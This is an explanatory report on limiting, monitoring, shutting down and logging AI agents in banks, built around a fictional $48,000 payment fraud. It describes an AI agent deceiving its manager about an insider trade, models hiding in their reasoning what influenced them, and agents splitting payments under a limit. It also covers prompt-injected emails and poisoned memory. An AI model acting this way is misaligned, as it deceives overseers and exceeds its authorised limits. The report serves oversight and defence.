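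Even the strongest credential doesn't show that an agent's instructions are sound, that nobody has deceived it, or that its permissions are suitable. It also doesn't reveal which systems the agent can change through somebody else's script. In the $48,000 fraud, the bank's own repair agent sent all five payments using permissions the bank had given it, and it could have proved its identity each time.

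## How much may an agent do before a person must approve?

An agent should act without approval only up to the amount the bank can afford to lose before somebody notices a fault, and only where the bank can undo most mistakes. A cap on each payment isn't enough. The payment repair agent had such a cap and still sent $48,000 to the wrong account, and a fault in it could cost millions in half an hour. A bank needs several limits at once, and the system that moves the money has to enforce them, because people can review only a small share of what a busy agent does.

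### Types of action limit

The most familiar limit is a cap on the value of each action, such as the repair agent's $10,000 cap. Banks set similar caps for staff, and they work fairly well because clerks can enter payments only so quickly. If a fault made the repair agent pay the wrong accounts at 40 payments a minute, and staff took 30 minutes to stop it, it could release 1,200 payments. At $10,000 each, the bank could lose up to $12 million.

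A daily limit of $250,000 would stop an agent after 25 payments of $10,000. At 40 payments a minute, it would reach that limit in less than 40 seconds, before anyone had read an alert.

A bank can also limit the number of payments in a day, or their speed. Let v be the largest payment the agent may make alone, r the number of payments per minute, t the minutes before somebody stops it, n the number allowed per day and D the daily total. The most the agent can lose in a day is then:

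L = min(v × r × t, v × n, D)

The smallest of the three figures determines the maximum loss from this fault. If that figure is the daily total of $250,000, cutting the speed limit from 40 payments a minute to 20 doesn't reduce the maximum loss, though it gives staff a little more time.

A daily limit can fail because of how the bank counts spending. Three copies of the agent, each with its own $250,000 limit, can lose $750,000. If the limit resets at midnight, a faulty agent can spend $250,000 just before midnight and another $250,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit would prevent this. Copies that share one limit can still exceed it if they all check the remaining amount at the same moment, so the payment system should reserve the money as part of the check.

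The table below shows what happens if the bank adds one limit at a time to the $10,000 cap. No regulator sets these numbers.

| Limit added to the $10,000 cap | Largest loss from the 30-minute fault | Loss from the five false payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $48,000 |
| 5 payments a minute | $1.5 million | $48,000 |
| 100 payments a day | $1 million | $48,000 |
| $250,000 a day, shared by all copies | $250,000 | $48,000 |
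| $250,000 a day for each of three copies | $750,000 | $48,000 |
| $10,000 per invoice | Depends on the fault | $9,600 |
| Approval for any new bank account | Depends on the fault | Nothing, if the reviewer spots the fraud |

The limits on speed, number and daily total do not stop the fraud, because five payments of $9,600 in a morning are normal. To stop it, the bank has to check who receives the money or what the payments are for.

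A rule on recipients could require approval before the agent pays an account number for the first time. Checking only the supplier's name would miss a fraudulent invoice that names a supplier the customer has paid for years but gives a new account number. One earlier payment shouldn't be enough to make an account count as known, because a fraudster could send a $50 invoice first and a larger one later. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to check whether a recipient's name matches the account number, which helps with this problem. If they don't match, the payment should go to a person, because the agent might go ahead despite the mismatch.

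A system can catch an agent splitting a payment to stay under its limit by adding up related payments, such as those towards the same invoice. The first $9,600 goes through, but the second payment needs approval because it would bring the total to $19,200. A better system checks the full invoice amount before releasing any money, because a $48,000 invoice is above the agent's limit however many payments the agent uses to settle it. American banks already look for customers who break up cash deposits to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is a crime. They could adapt some of the same software to watch their agents.

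The cap should also depend on whether the bank can reverse the action. Staff can usually correct a transfer between one customer's accounts in minutes, but they can't take back money sent to another bank. An agent could reasonably have a cap of $100,000 for the internal transfer and $10,000 for the payment to another bank.

A sensible starting limit for the agent's daily total is the total from its busiest normal day plus some margin. If the limit is too tight, the agent will hit it every month-end, and staff will get used to raising it without asking why.

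### How can a bank limit actions with no price?

A dollar limit never applies when an agent closes an account or refuses a loan, because these actions cost the bank almost nothing on the day. The customer bears the harm, as when a business can't pay its staff because its account was closed on payday.

The simplest substitute is a limit on the number of actions. An agent might close up to ten accounts a day, after which a person must approve any more. The bank can also allow the agent to decide in one direction only, so that it approves small loans alone but can only propose refusals. Delaying an action helps too, because if an account closure takes effect after five days and the bank tells the customer on the first day, the customer has time to object.

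Some banks may prefer to set the limit by putting a estimated price on each wrongful action. If a wrongful account closure costs about $2,000 in staff time and compensation to put right, a budget of $20,000 a day allows the agent ten closures a day without approval. The price is rough, but it lets the bank compare an agent that closes accounts with one that sends payments. The limit without approval should be zero where the bank can't repair the harm with money, as with an unlawful refusal of credit, because a price makes no sense there.

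Limits on the number of decisions also miss patterns across them. An agent allowed to refuse 20 applicants a day stays within its limit even if all 20 belong to the same group, which is why de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues wanted combined outcomes to be monitored. The Financial Stability Board suggests letting customers appeal against decisions such as loan refusals, but this helps only those who know about appeals and have the patience to use them.

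Waiting for approval can be riskier than letting an agent act. If an agent detects that a thief is emptying an account, the money may be gone by the time a person approves a freeze. A bank could let the agent freeze the account for one hour without approval, after which the freeze ends unless a person confirms it. This would block the thief for that hour without locking out a wrongly suspected customer all weekend if nobody reviews the case.

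### Where should the limit be?

A bank could write "never release more than $10,000 without approval" in the repair agent's instructions. The model would usually comply, but prompt injection might override the instruction. Even without an attacker, a model that follows the rule 99.9% of the time and meets 50 payments above the limit each day will release one without approval about every 20 days. It also can't stay within a shared daily total unless it has access to what the other copies have spent.

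The payment system is a better place for the limit because it compares two numbers the same way every time and doesn't read emails. It needs to identify the agent making each request, keep the running total and reject anything above the limit until a person has approved it. The agent must not have write access to the limit, the running total or the list of approved bank accounts. If another agent can change that list, the combined-permissions problem returns.

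Putting the limit in the instructions is still worthwhile, because an agent that has been told to send large payments for approval will waste less time on requests that the system rejects. If an agent tries to pay $48,000, is rejected and then tries five payments of $9,600, that pattern is also a clear warning to the bank, as long as somebody looks at rejected requests.

The Financial Stability Board suggests similar controls in its voluntary practices, including approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems and having a person carry out each payment. That is the safest design, but it gives up much of the speed banks want from agents, so it suits large or unusual payments better than routine repairs.

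### What happened in automated trading

Long before banks had AI agents, trading firms had to deal with software that spends money quickly. The best-known failure happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that installed new trading software in the summer of 2012. A technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers. On 1 August, customer orders on that server set off old code that Knight no longer used, which kept sending orders because it had no way to detect that the customer orders had already been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

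The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm relied on staff to watch a screen. Its systems had also sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked.

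Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, its first penalty for breaking the rule. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on US markets to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, and others that reject orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. The size check can cover orders over a short period as well as single orders. With few exceptions, the broker itself must control these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

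The EU has more detailed rules for firms that trade with algorithms, in force since 2018. They require:

- limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages sent to a market
- a counter that disables a trading strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on
- a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all orders that have not yet been executed

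The EU rules also let a firm send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

These rules can apply to an AI agent that sends orders to a market, but not to one that repairs payments. Most of the ideas would transfer easily to payment repair. For example, a repeated-execution counter would have flagged five identical payments for one invoice if the bank had set the limit low enough.

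A payment agent probably needs tighter limits than a trading algorithm handling the same amounts. Knight built up positions worth about $6.65 billion but lost only around 7% of that, because it could sell or buy back the shares. A payment to a fraudster can be lost entirely. The $12 million from the repair agent's fault might therefore be as serious as a trading error on a position many times larger.

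### Singapore's SAFR checkpoint

The closest equivalent for AI agents is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper published in Singapore on 3 July 2026. MAS produced it with financial institutions and technology companies. According to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), it has eight industry co-authors, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Treblle published that article and sells software that monitors the connections agents use, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise how much of SAFR depends on those connections.

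SAFR is an industry proposal that describes a checkpoint between an agent deciding on an action and carrying it out. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't predict what future guidance will contain.

Before acting, the agent produces a "governance envelope". This is a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The envelope then passes through four components:

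1. **Agent identity.** The checkpoint matches the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies it against that agent's registry entry. It does this before evaluating anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the institution's own rulebook. It can include internal policies, regulations, rules for particular products and mandates from users.
3. **Disposition engine.** This compares the action with the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring.
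4. **Audit log.** This records each decision in a way that should reveal later tampering.

So SAFR depends on a register. An agent with no entry in it fails at the first step, provided its requests go through the checkpoint.

#### The five payments at the checkpoint

The repair agent would pass the identity check, since it is a registered agent using its own login. If the rulebook contained only the $10,000 cap, the disposition engine would execute all five payments automatically. How well the checkpoint works depends on the rules the bank sets. A rule on new bank accounts would send the first payment to a person.

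The envelope could also help catch the fraud. Boksic reports that SAFR separates general controls, such as spending limits, from controls specific to AI, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence. The repair agent's envelope would show that the new bank details came only from one email. A bank could escalate any change of bank details that rests on an email alone, a narrower rule than reviewing every new account.

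SAFR also lists five factors for choosing an outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. These apply to payments and to actions that have no monetary value. Closing an account, for example, might score low on financial materiality but high on severity for the customer, so it would go to a person. The last factor is harder to use in a new deployment because the bank first needs a record of what is normal for the agent.

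The "observe" outcome makes sense for a draft email or an internal transfer that staff can reverse later. It needs more care for a payment to another bank, because observing the payment does not stop the money from leaving.

#### Two ways to install it

According to Fintech News Singapore, institutions can build the checkpoint in two ways. With native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that existing agents send to other systems.

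A gateway is easier to add to an agent that a supplier built, and it checks the actual request. But it only checks requests that pass through it. If the repair agent has another route to the payment queue, the bank needs to close that route or put the limit in the queue as well. A gateway also wouldn't flag a case note headed "address confirmed" as dangerous unless somebody had configured it to account for the script that copies addresses.

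Native integration gives reviewers more information about the agent's reasons, but that information comes from the agent. The white paper acknowledges that an attacker could use a hidden instruction to make an agent produce a false but consistent envelope, as Boksic notes, so the amount and account number should always come from the payment request. The agent's explanation can give a reviewer leads, but the bank shouldn't release money because the explanation is convincing.

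JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board in the same month that it opposed uniform controls for all agents. Its involvement in SAFR conflicts with that position less than it might seem, because SAFR standardises the checkpoint and the record, while each institution writes its own rules and sets its own thresholds.

#### What the case studies show

The examples in the white paper come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) summarises the three kinds of work they cover. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within predefined mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and produce structured assessments. In client engagement, they draft materials within approved limits on content.

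The examples suggest that the design can fit quite different jobs and that large firms were willing to try it, but they are much weaker evidence that it prevents losses. Agents in two of the three areas mostly produce text, so a checkpoint's hardest job, stopping a bad payment in time, arises mainly in the payments examples. MAS's account of the results covers efficiency and productivity, but not how many actions the checkpoint blocked, how many bad ones it let through or how long people took to decide the escalated cases.

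Further trials may provide more evidence. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* reports that Singapore's Future of Finance Institute will support industry pilots and experiments in a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing. Banks that join could help most by publishing their rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals.

### Can people keep up with escalations?

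Every limit that requires approval adds work for reviewers. Suppose a larger bank has a repair agent that handles 2,000 payments a day, and a careful review takes four minutes. If 6% of payments need approval, the 120 reviews take one person a full eight-hour day. If 30% need approval, the 600 reviews take 40 hours, or five people reviewing all day without breaks. A single reviewer would have only 48 seconds for each of those payments.

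The other limits must also suit this volume of payments. A daily limit of $250,000 would allow the 1,880 payments the agent released without approval at the 6% rate to average only about $133 each. This bank would need a higher daily limit, so it would depend more on its rules about speed and recipients.

The Financial Stability Board considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows, because one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. It also lists as a common misconception the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. The suggestions on oversight described here come from the Board's June draft. The Board has since released its final report, which also has 12 practices (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026).

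#### Approval by habit

Reviewers who see a long run of good recommendations tend to stop checking them. Researchers identified this tendency, called automation bias, long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than volunteers without the aid did. They also followed some of its wrong recommendations even though other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted them.

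Medicine has a related problem. In a review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts they saw when prescribing by computer. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, but a doctor who dismisses many irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

Neither study involved bank staff or AI agents, so the percentages don't apply here. BNY and UBS both have people approve their agents' work, but they don't appear to have published how often reviewers reject it. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether having a human approve every payment is a real control.

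The medical evidence also suggests that escalating more payments can make a bank less safe. Suppose four of the 2,000 payments are fraudulent. A narrow rule sends 120 payments, including three of the fraudulent ones, to reviewers who have four minutes for each and catch 90% of the fraud they see. They stop an average of 2.7 fraudulent payments a day. A broad rule sends 600 payments, including all four fraudulent ones, but the hurried reviewers catch only half and stop two. These catch rates are invented, but a bank could measure its own.

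#### Making approval worth the time

The easiest improvement is to escalate fewer payments and choose them better. A $9,000 payment to a supplier that the customer has paid every month for six years probably doesn't need a person's approval, while a $900 payment to an account that first appeared in this morning's email may well need it. If the bank chose payments by value alone, it would review neither of these under the $10,000 cap and both under a $500 cap.

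The reviewer also needs information the agent did not have. A reviewer who reads the same false email and the same summary will probably repeat the agent's mistake. To check new bank details, somebody should call the supplier on a number the bank already had. That may take longer than four minutes, which is another reason to escalate selectively.

SAFR, as quoted by Boksic, criticises the typical escalation in firms now as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. A good escalation has a named approver, a deadline and a default action if nobody answers. By default, the bank should hold a payment to a new account, but it should probably lift a temporary freeze on a customer's account.

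The Financial Stability Board wants institutions to check whether their reviewers are effective. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions and investigating two kinds of reviewer: those who always approve an agent's recommendations, and those who override it so often that the agent may be performing badly. A good agent should get most of its requests approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless. Approving each request in six seconds is more suspicious. An auditor can check by including test payments that the reviewer ought to reject.

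Under what the Board calls "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, AI monitors performance and sends alerts, while people remain in control. This helps with volume, provided the monitoring AI doesn't rely on the same model and the same email as the agent. The Board adds that the institution and its staff remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. In its updated agentic AI framework, as summarised by Rajah & Tann Asia, IMDA similarly encourages organisations to require approval at significant checkpoints and to combine automated monitoring with human audits.

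This suggests that most banks should combine fixed limits with human approval. Fixed limits should stop the fast, expensive faults, because no reviewer could react in time. People should decide the few cases where judgement or a phone call can reveal information the system doesn't have.

### What can a shutdown no longer undo?

The Financial Stability Board uses the term "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual return from automatic to human operation. A bank might first take away the repair agent's permission to release payments but still let it correct spelling mistakes in addresses, so that some work can continue while staff find out what went wrong.

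The repair agent's register entry describes a simpler shutdown method, in which the payments control desk disables the agent's login. This prevents new requests but may not stop payments the agent has already released into the queue, which could go out minutes after the desk reports that the agent is off. The EU's kill function for trading cancels orders that are still waiting, and a bank's shutdown procedure should also cancel queued payments.

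Shutdown can also leave work half finished. If staff stop the agent after three of five legitimate instalments, somebody has to pay the other two without repeating the first three. The bank needs a list of what the agent had started and how far it got. It also needs enough trained people to take over the queue, and they are harder to find if the agent has been doing the job for years.

After a payment leaves the bank, the chance of recovering it depends on the payment system. In the United States, payments are final once they settle on Fedwire, which handles large transfers, or on the instant networks FedNow and RTP. The sending bank can ask for the money back but cannot simply reverse the payment. The slower ACH network allows reversals within five banking days of settlement, but only for a few errors, such as a duplicate payment or a wrong recipient. Even then, the recipient may have emptied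 the account. The Board warns that it can be "difficult or impossible" for people to remedy an agent's unauthorised actions.

A bank can make payments easier to undo by holding them before they leave. In the fault that releases 40 payments of $10,000 a minute, suppose the system holds each payment for h minutes and staff stop the agent after t minutes, cancelling everything still on hold. The loss is then:

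loss = $10,000 × 40 × max(0, t − h)

A 30-minute fault costs $12 million with no hold, $4 million with a 20-minute hold, and nothing with a 30-minute hold.

Holds slow customers' payments and make little sense for payments that have to arrive within seconds. The bank could hold only payments to new accounts or those made in unusually quick succession. Holds work best against faults that staff notice quickly. A hold would probably not have saved the $48,000, because the real supplier might not chase an unpaid invoice for weeks.

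## What must be logged to reconstruct what an agent did?

A bank needs eight kinds of record to reconstruct an agent's action, and a shared identifier to link them. The agent's own explanation can't replace any of these records, because models often leave out what influenced their actions. An examiner with complete records could trace the $48,000 fraud from the ledger back to the false email, but might well misidentify the cause if one record were missing.

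Ren and colleagues suggest testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including the agent's inputs, what it retrieved, its tool calls, its output and anything a person did. Many banks' payment logs would probably fail this test because banks designed them to track payments. For example, they would show five payments of $9,600, the account that received them and the agent's login, but not where the agent got the account number.

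### The eight records

| Record | What it should hold | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each email, file or customer record the agent read, with its source and time | What the agent knew when it acted |
| Model and configuration | Model version, settings, version of the instructions, available tools | Whether the agent that acted is the same as the one running now |
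| Memory | Each note the agent saved or read, and where the note came from | How a fact travelled from one step or case to another |
| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient, content and any task handed over | Which agent introduced an error |
| Tool calls and replies | Every request in full, every reply, and any errors and retries | What the agent tried to do and what it found out |
| Limit check | The amount checked, the limit in force and the result | Whether a limit failed or was too loose |
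| Approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw, or that no approval was necessary | Whether anyone authorised the action |
| Outcome | Entries in the bank's ledger and the payment network's confirmation | Whether the money moved, and where |

No regulator has set this list, and Ren and colleagues found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents. The list combines their test with the limits and approvals that a payment agent needs. JPMorgan Chase sent a similar list to the Financial Stability Board in July, covering what an agent retrieves, its memory, tools and plans, what triggered it, and decisions about its authority. The bank also wants to record how authority passes along a chain of agents, which matters if an agent with a low limit can hand work to one with a higher limit.

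The outcome is easy to leave out of the log because the ledger seems to cover it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) says a market must know, among other things, whether the other side delivered the service an agent paid for. For payment repair, the equivalent is whether the real supplier got its money. The bank's ledger can't show this, since it would have balanced even after the fraud.

Some experimental evidence supports storing inputs and configuration. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of AI agents and asked another AI system to find the step at which each failure became inevitable. It found the right step in 30% of cases with complete records, but in 17% without the inputs and the background information on the agents and their configuration. None of these runs came from a bank, but a payment agent's log would lack the same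 information if it kept only what the agent wrote.

Storing every input means copying a lot of customer data. For an email, a bank could instead store a link to the original and a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. This works only if nobody deletes the email, because the hash can show that the email has changed but not what it used to contain.

The bank should also record when an agent used no tools or needed no approval. An empty list of tool calls can mean either that the agent used no tools or that the recorder failed (Khatchadourian, 2026, *Replayable Financial Agents*). As in the register, a blank is ambiguous, so the approval field should say "none required" when no approval was needed.

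### How a shared identifier links the records

These records are kept in different systems. The mail system has the email, the agent's software has the tool calls, the payment system has the limit check, and the ledger has the debit. To link them, the bank gives each case a number when the agent starts work, and every system the agent uses stores that number with its record.

Each step also needs its own number and the number of the step that led to it. Suppose that in case R-5521 the agent finds an email in step 2, saves an account number from it in step 3, and releases a payment using that number in step 6. Step 6 points to step 3, which points to step 2, so a reviewer can trace the payment back to the email.

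Without these numbers, the reviewer has to match records by time and amount. If 40 copies of the agent are working at once under one login, the reviewer can't tell from the times which copy read which email. Retries cause a similar problem, and Khatchadourian recommends keeping each attempt distinguishable because a later success can otherwise hide an earlier failure.

The ledger is likely to be the weak point, because an old payment system may have no field for a case number. The bank can work around this with a small table that links each case and step to the payment reference the old system already produces.

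Ren and colleagues propose labelling the links too. A link might show that a note derives from an email, that an order used a note, or that one agent delegated a task to another. They would also mark each link as observed by software, declared by the agent or inferred afterwards. In the repair agent's case, software can observe that the agent opened the email before paying. The agent may only declare that the account number came from that email, but the bank can easily check this by comparing the digits.

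### Reconstructing the $48,000 error

With complete records, the fictional fraud would look like this:

1. At 08:52 an email that appears to come from the customer reaches the bank. It gives a new account number for one of the customer's suppliers.
2. At 09:14 a $48,000 payment to that supplier comes back rejected because of a mistyped account number. The repair agent opens it as case R-5521, running model version 4.1 with version 12 of its instructions.
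3. At 09:15 the agent searches the customer's emails for the supplier's name, finds the false email and saves the new account number in its memory.
4. At 09:16 it looks up the supplier's sanctions result, which is clear, and replaces the rejected payment with five payments of $9,600 to the new account.
5. At 09:17 the payment system compares each payment with the $10,000 limit. All five pass, and the system records that no approval was necessary.
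6. By 09:18 the agent has released all five. The ledger shows five debits, and the payment network confirms that the receiving bank has accepted them.

An examiner would read this backwards, starting with the debits. The limit check shows that the payment system worked as the bank had set it up. The examiner would then trace the memory record to the search, and the search to the email. Comparing version 12 of the instructions with version 11, the examiner would also find a new line that lets the agent pay in instalments if a supplier accepts them, which probably explains why the agent split the payment.

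If one record is missing, the inquiry may continue and reach the wrong conclusion. Without the memory record, the bank can't trace the account number in the payments, and the obvious explanation is that the model invented it. The bank might then replace the model and leave the agent reading false emails. Without the old instructions, the splitting looks like an attempt to get around the agent's limit, when somebody at the bank had in effect allowed it.

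Other gaps do stop the inquiry. If the log holds the agent's search but not the reply, the examiner knows that the agent looked through the customer's emails but not which one it relied on. If the log has the reply but the mail system has lost the original email, nobody can establish who sent it. Without a record of the limit check, the examiner can't tell whether the limit failed or was badly designed. If the approval record is missing, the duty supervisor comes under suspicion despite never having seen the payments. And if the bank doesn't log messages between agents, the examiner can't rule out that the customer email agent supplied the account number.

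If the log omits the outcome, the examiner has only the payment system's reply that it released the money. A released payment can still fail later, so the reply doesn't prove a loss.

Once the examiner has found the email, they can follow the same links forwards to find every case in which an agent read it or used a note derived from it. This search would find any other payments to the fraudster. Ren and colleagues found no agent design that records which later decisions relied on which stored belief. Without that record, a bank could find one fraud and miss later ones.

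### What the survey of trading agents found

In a November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues examine what a firm must record before anyone can audit an AI agent that trades securities. They list ten signals, ordered from most to least often recorded in published studies. The equivalents for the repair agent in the right-hand column don't come from the survey.

| Signal | Equivalent for the repair agent |
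|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | Its stated reason for changing the account number |
| Time-stamped inputs | The false email and its time of arrival |
| Model version and configuration | Model version 4.1, instructions version 12 |
| Messages between agents | None in this case |
| Evaluation over time | How many of its past repairs turned out to be right |
| State and memory | The saved account number |
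| Order linked to intent | Each payment linked to the invoice and the limit check |
| Human intervention | "No approval necessary" |
| External records | The payment network's confirmation |
| Identical-input replay | The same case run again |

Tool calls have no row of their own. That suits a trading agent whose main action is an order, but a bank agent may touch five systems in one case, so it needs a separate record of its tool calls.

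The survey also ranks evidence roughly as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

1. the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence
2. internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory
3. running the decision again, or testing the agent under stress
4. inspecting the inside of the model
5. confirmation from outside, such as a broker's statement

The rank depends on where the evidence comes from, how directly it supports the claim, and who could have changed it. Ren and colleagues conclude that every stage of an agent's work should have at least one source of evidence the agent doesn't control. The repair agent has two good ones, the mail system's copy of the email and the payment network's confirmation.

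The ranking measures how far to trust a piece of evidence, not how much it explains. The network's confirmation is excellent proof that the money moved, but it doesn't help explain why. A bank that rents a model mostly can't inspect it, because inspection usually requires access to the model's internal numbers.

To see what researchers record in practice, Ren and colleagues coded each study they had classified for which of the ten signals it kept as evidence. They were fairly strict. For example, naming the model didn't count as recording its version, but comparing behaviour across training cutoffs did. One person did the coding, often from summaries instead of full papers, so Ren and colleagues call the codes provisional.

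They then looked for studies that recorded five things together: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from order to intent, the model's version and configuration, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Alpha Arena, in which models traded cryptocurrency with real money, recorded inputs, reasoning and order links but no approvals. Authority-Inference Separation, a design that keeps authorisation outside the model, recorded order links, approvals and the policy version but not the reasoning behind the order.

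That finding is about research papers, not banks. Many of the studies are backtests or simulations with nobody to approve anything, so the lack of recorded approvals isn't surprising. The survey gives no evidence about banks' own logs, which could be much better or much worse.

#### Does this apply outside trading?

The findings about memory, explanations and repeatability should apply to most bank work, because they reflect how the language model behaves rather than how the market does. In TradeTrap, one of the studies in the survey, researchers tampered with trading agents' records and memory. False memories persisted across sessions, and large losses built up without triggering the usual safeguards. A false account number in a repair agent's memory could persist in the same way.

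Much of the rest of the survey doesn't apply to other bank work. A large part of it covers models whose training data includes how past markets turned out, which hardly matters when an agent corrects an account number. The outside evidence for checking an agent's work also differs between jobs. A trading agent can compare its position with a broker's statement every day, while a bank may hear of a misdirected payment only when the supplier complains. Loan refusals are harder still to check, because no outside record shows whether the applicant would have repaid.

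### Why is the agent's own explanation weak evidence?

The repair agent's case note might read "supplier's new account confirmed by email". An examiner could take this to mean that somebody had checked, even though the records would show only that an email existed.

The thinking that reasoning models write out before they answer can omit what influenced the answer, so it is not a reliable log. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when the hint changes its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment of this kind in which reasoning models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

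A more recent experiment comes closer to the false email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, such as their political views. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in emails, notes or browsing history returned by a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to mention in their reasoning that the answer had been tailored if the information came from a tool. The share of cases with undisclosed influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with the tool, depending on the model.

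Telling the models to credit their sources didn't reliably help. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven models whose gap narrowed, the main reason was that they became less open about the user's message.

The experiment was about opinions, though, and a bank account number is a fact that the agent needs to do its job. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. So the repair agent would probably mention the email. It is much less likely to reliably explain why it trusted the email, for example because it sounded urgent or matched the style of earlier ones.

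An agent can also deceive outright. The survey describes an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader under pressure, received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

A bank should still keep the agent's explanation, labelled as a claim, because a mismatch between it and the records is often worth knowing about.

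### Can software find the faulty step?

When several agents work together, a log can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tested whether AI can read it and find the mistake. The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in May 2025 in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success.

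The best method for naming the right agent was to read the whole log at once, which succeeded in 53.5% of cases. Reading the log one step at a time worked best for finding the decisive step, but it scored 14.2%, only slightly better than the roughly 11.6% expected from random guessing.

These scores are out of date. In October 2026, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step on the same 184 failures. Its system first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the error along those links. The same newer model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read the whole log at once without the links. Most of the gain in finding the step therefore came from the method. This is also a good reason to record the links in the log, so that nobody has to guess them later.

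Single agents are easier to investigate. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out of its tests on Who&When Pro, a newer collection, because AI already finds nearly all of their errors there. That is encouraging for the repair agent, but researchers planted those errors, and planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones.

Even the good scores may be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can do well partly by exploiting where in the log the labelled mistakes tend to fall. A method can also blame the right agent for the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one group of failures but found the right step in only 6.9%.

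Researchers also disagree about what counts as the decisive step. Suppose a supervisor had approved the $48,000 payment without checking it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive step would be the agent's acceptance of the email. Chen and colleagues would instead choose the supervisor's approval, because the bank could still have recovered until the supervisor, who was responsible for checking, missed the error. A bank needs to fix both failures, so it shouldn't use its software to look for a single cause.

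### What OpenTelemetry covers and leaves out

OpenTelemetry is a free, supplier-neutral standard for recording what software does. It describes a job as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, end time, status and a pointer to the operation that triggered it. These pointers form the chain of step numbers described above, so a bank that adopts the standard gets much of the linking without having to build it.

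Its conventions for generative AI add common field names for the agent's name, the model, the tool it called, the conversation and the amount of text processed. Developers can also choose to record the text of messages and tool calls. With common names, a bank can read logs from several suppliers in the same way. The conventions are still in development, so the names may change.

They have no standard place for the facts that matter most in a bank. Ren and colleagues mention two of these facts, the time at which an input was valid and the intent behind an order. For the repair agent, the bank would also have to add the invoice, the old and new account numbers, the limit in force, the approver and the ledger reference. Developers can add such fields, but every bank will then name them differently, which makes work harder for an examiner who inspects several banks.

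Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested how much a basic log of this kind reveals. They built 216 faulty runs in which an agent picked a valid reference to the wrong record, and a later step acted on it. This is much like using a real account number that belongs to the wrong person. Five AI models then tried to find where each fault began.

With the full record, the models found the originating step in 34% to 97% of cases. When the researchers kept only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, the models still detected almost every failure but found the originating step in at most 0.5% of cases. They nearly always identified the step where the damage appeared as the origin. Removing only the content of the agent's decision from the full record reduced the share of cases in which the models found the originating step to zero for all five models.

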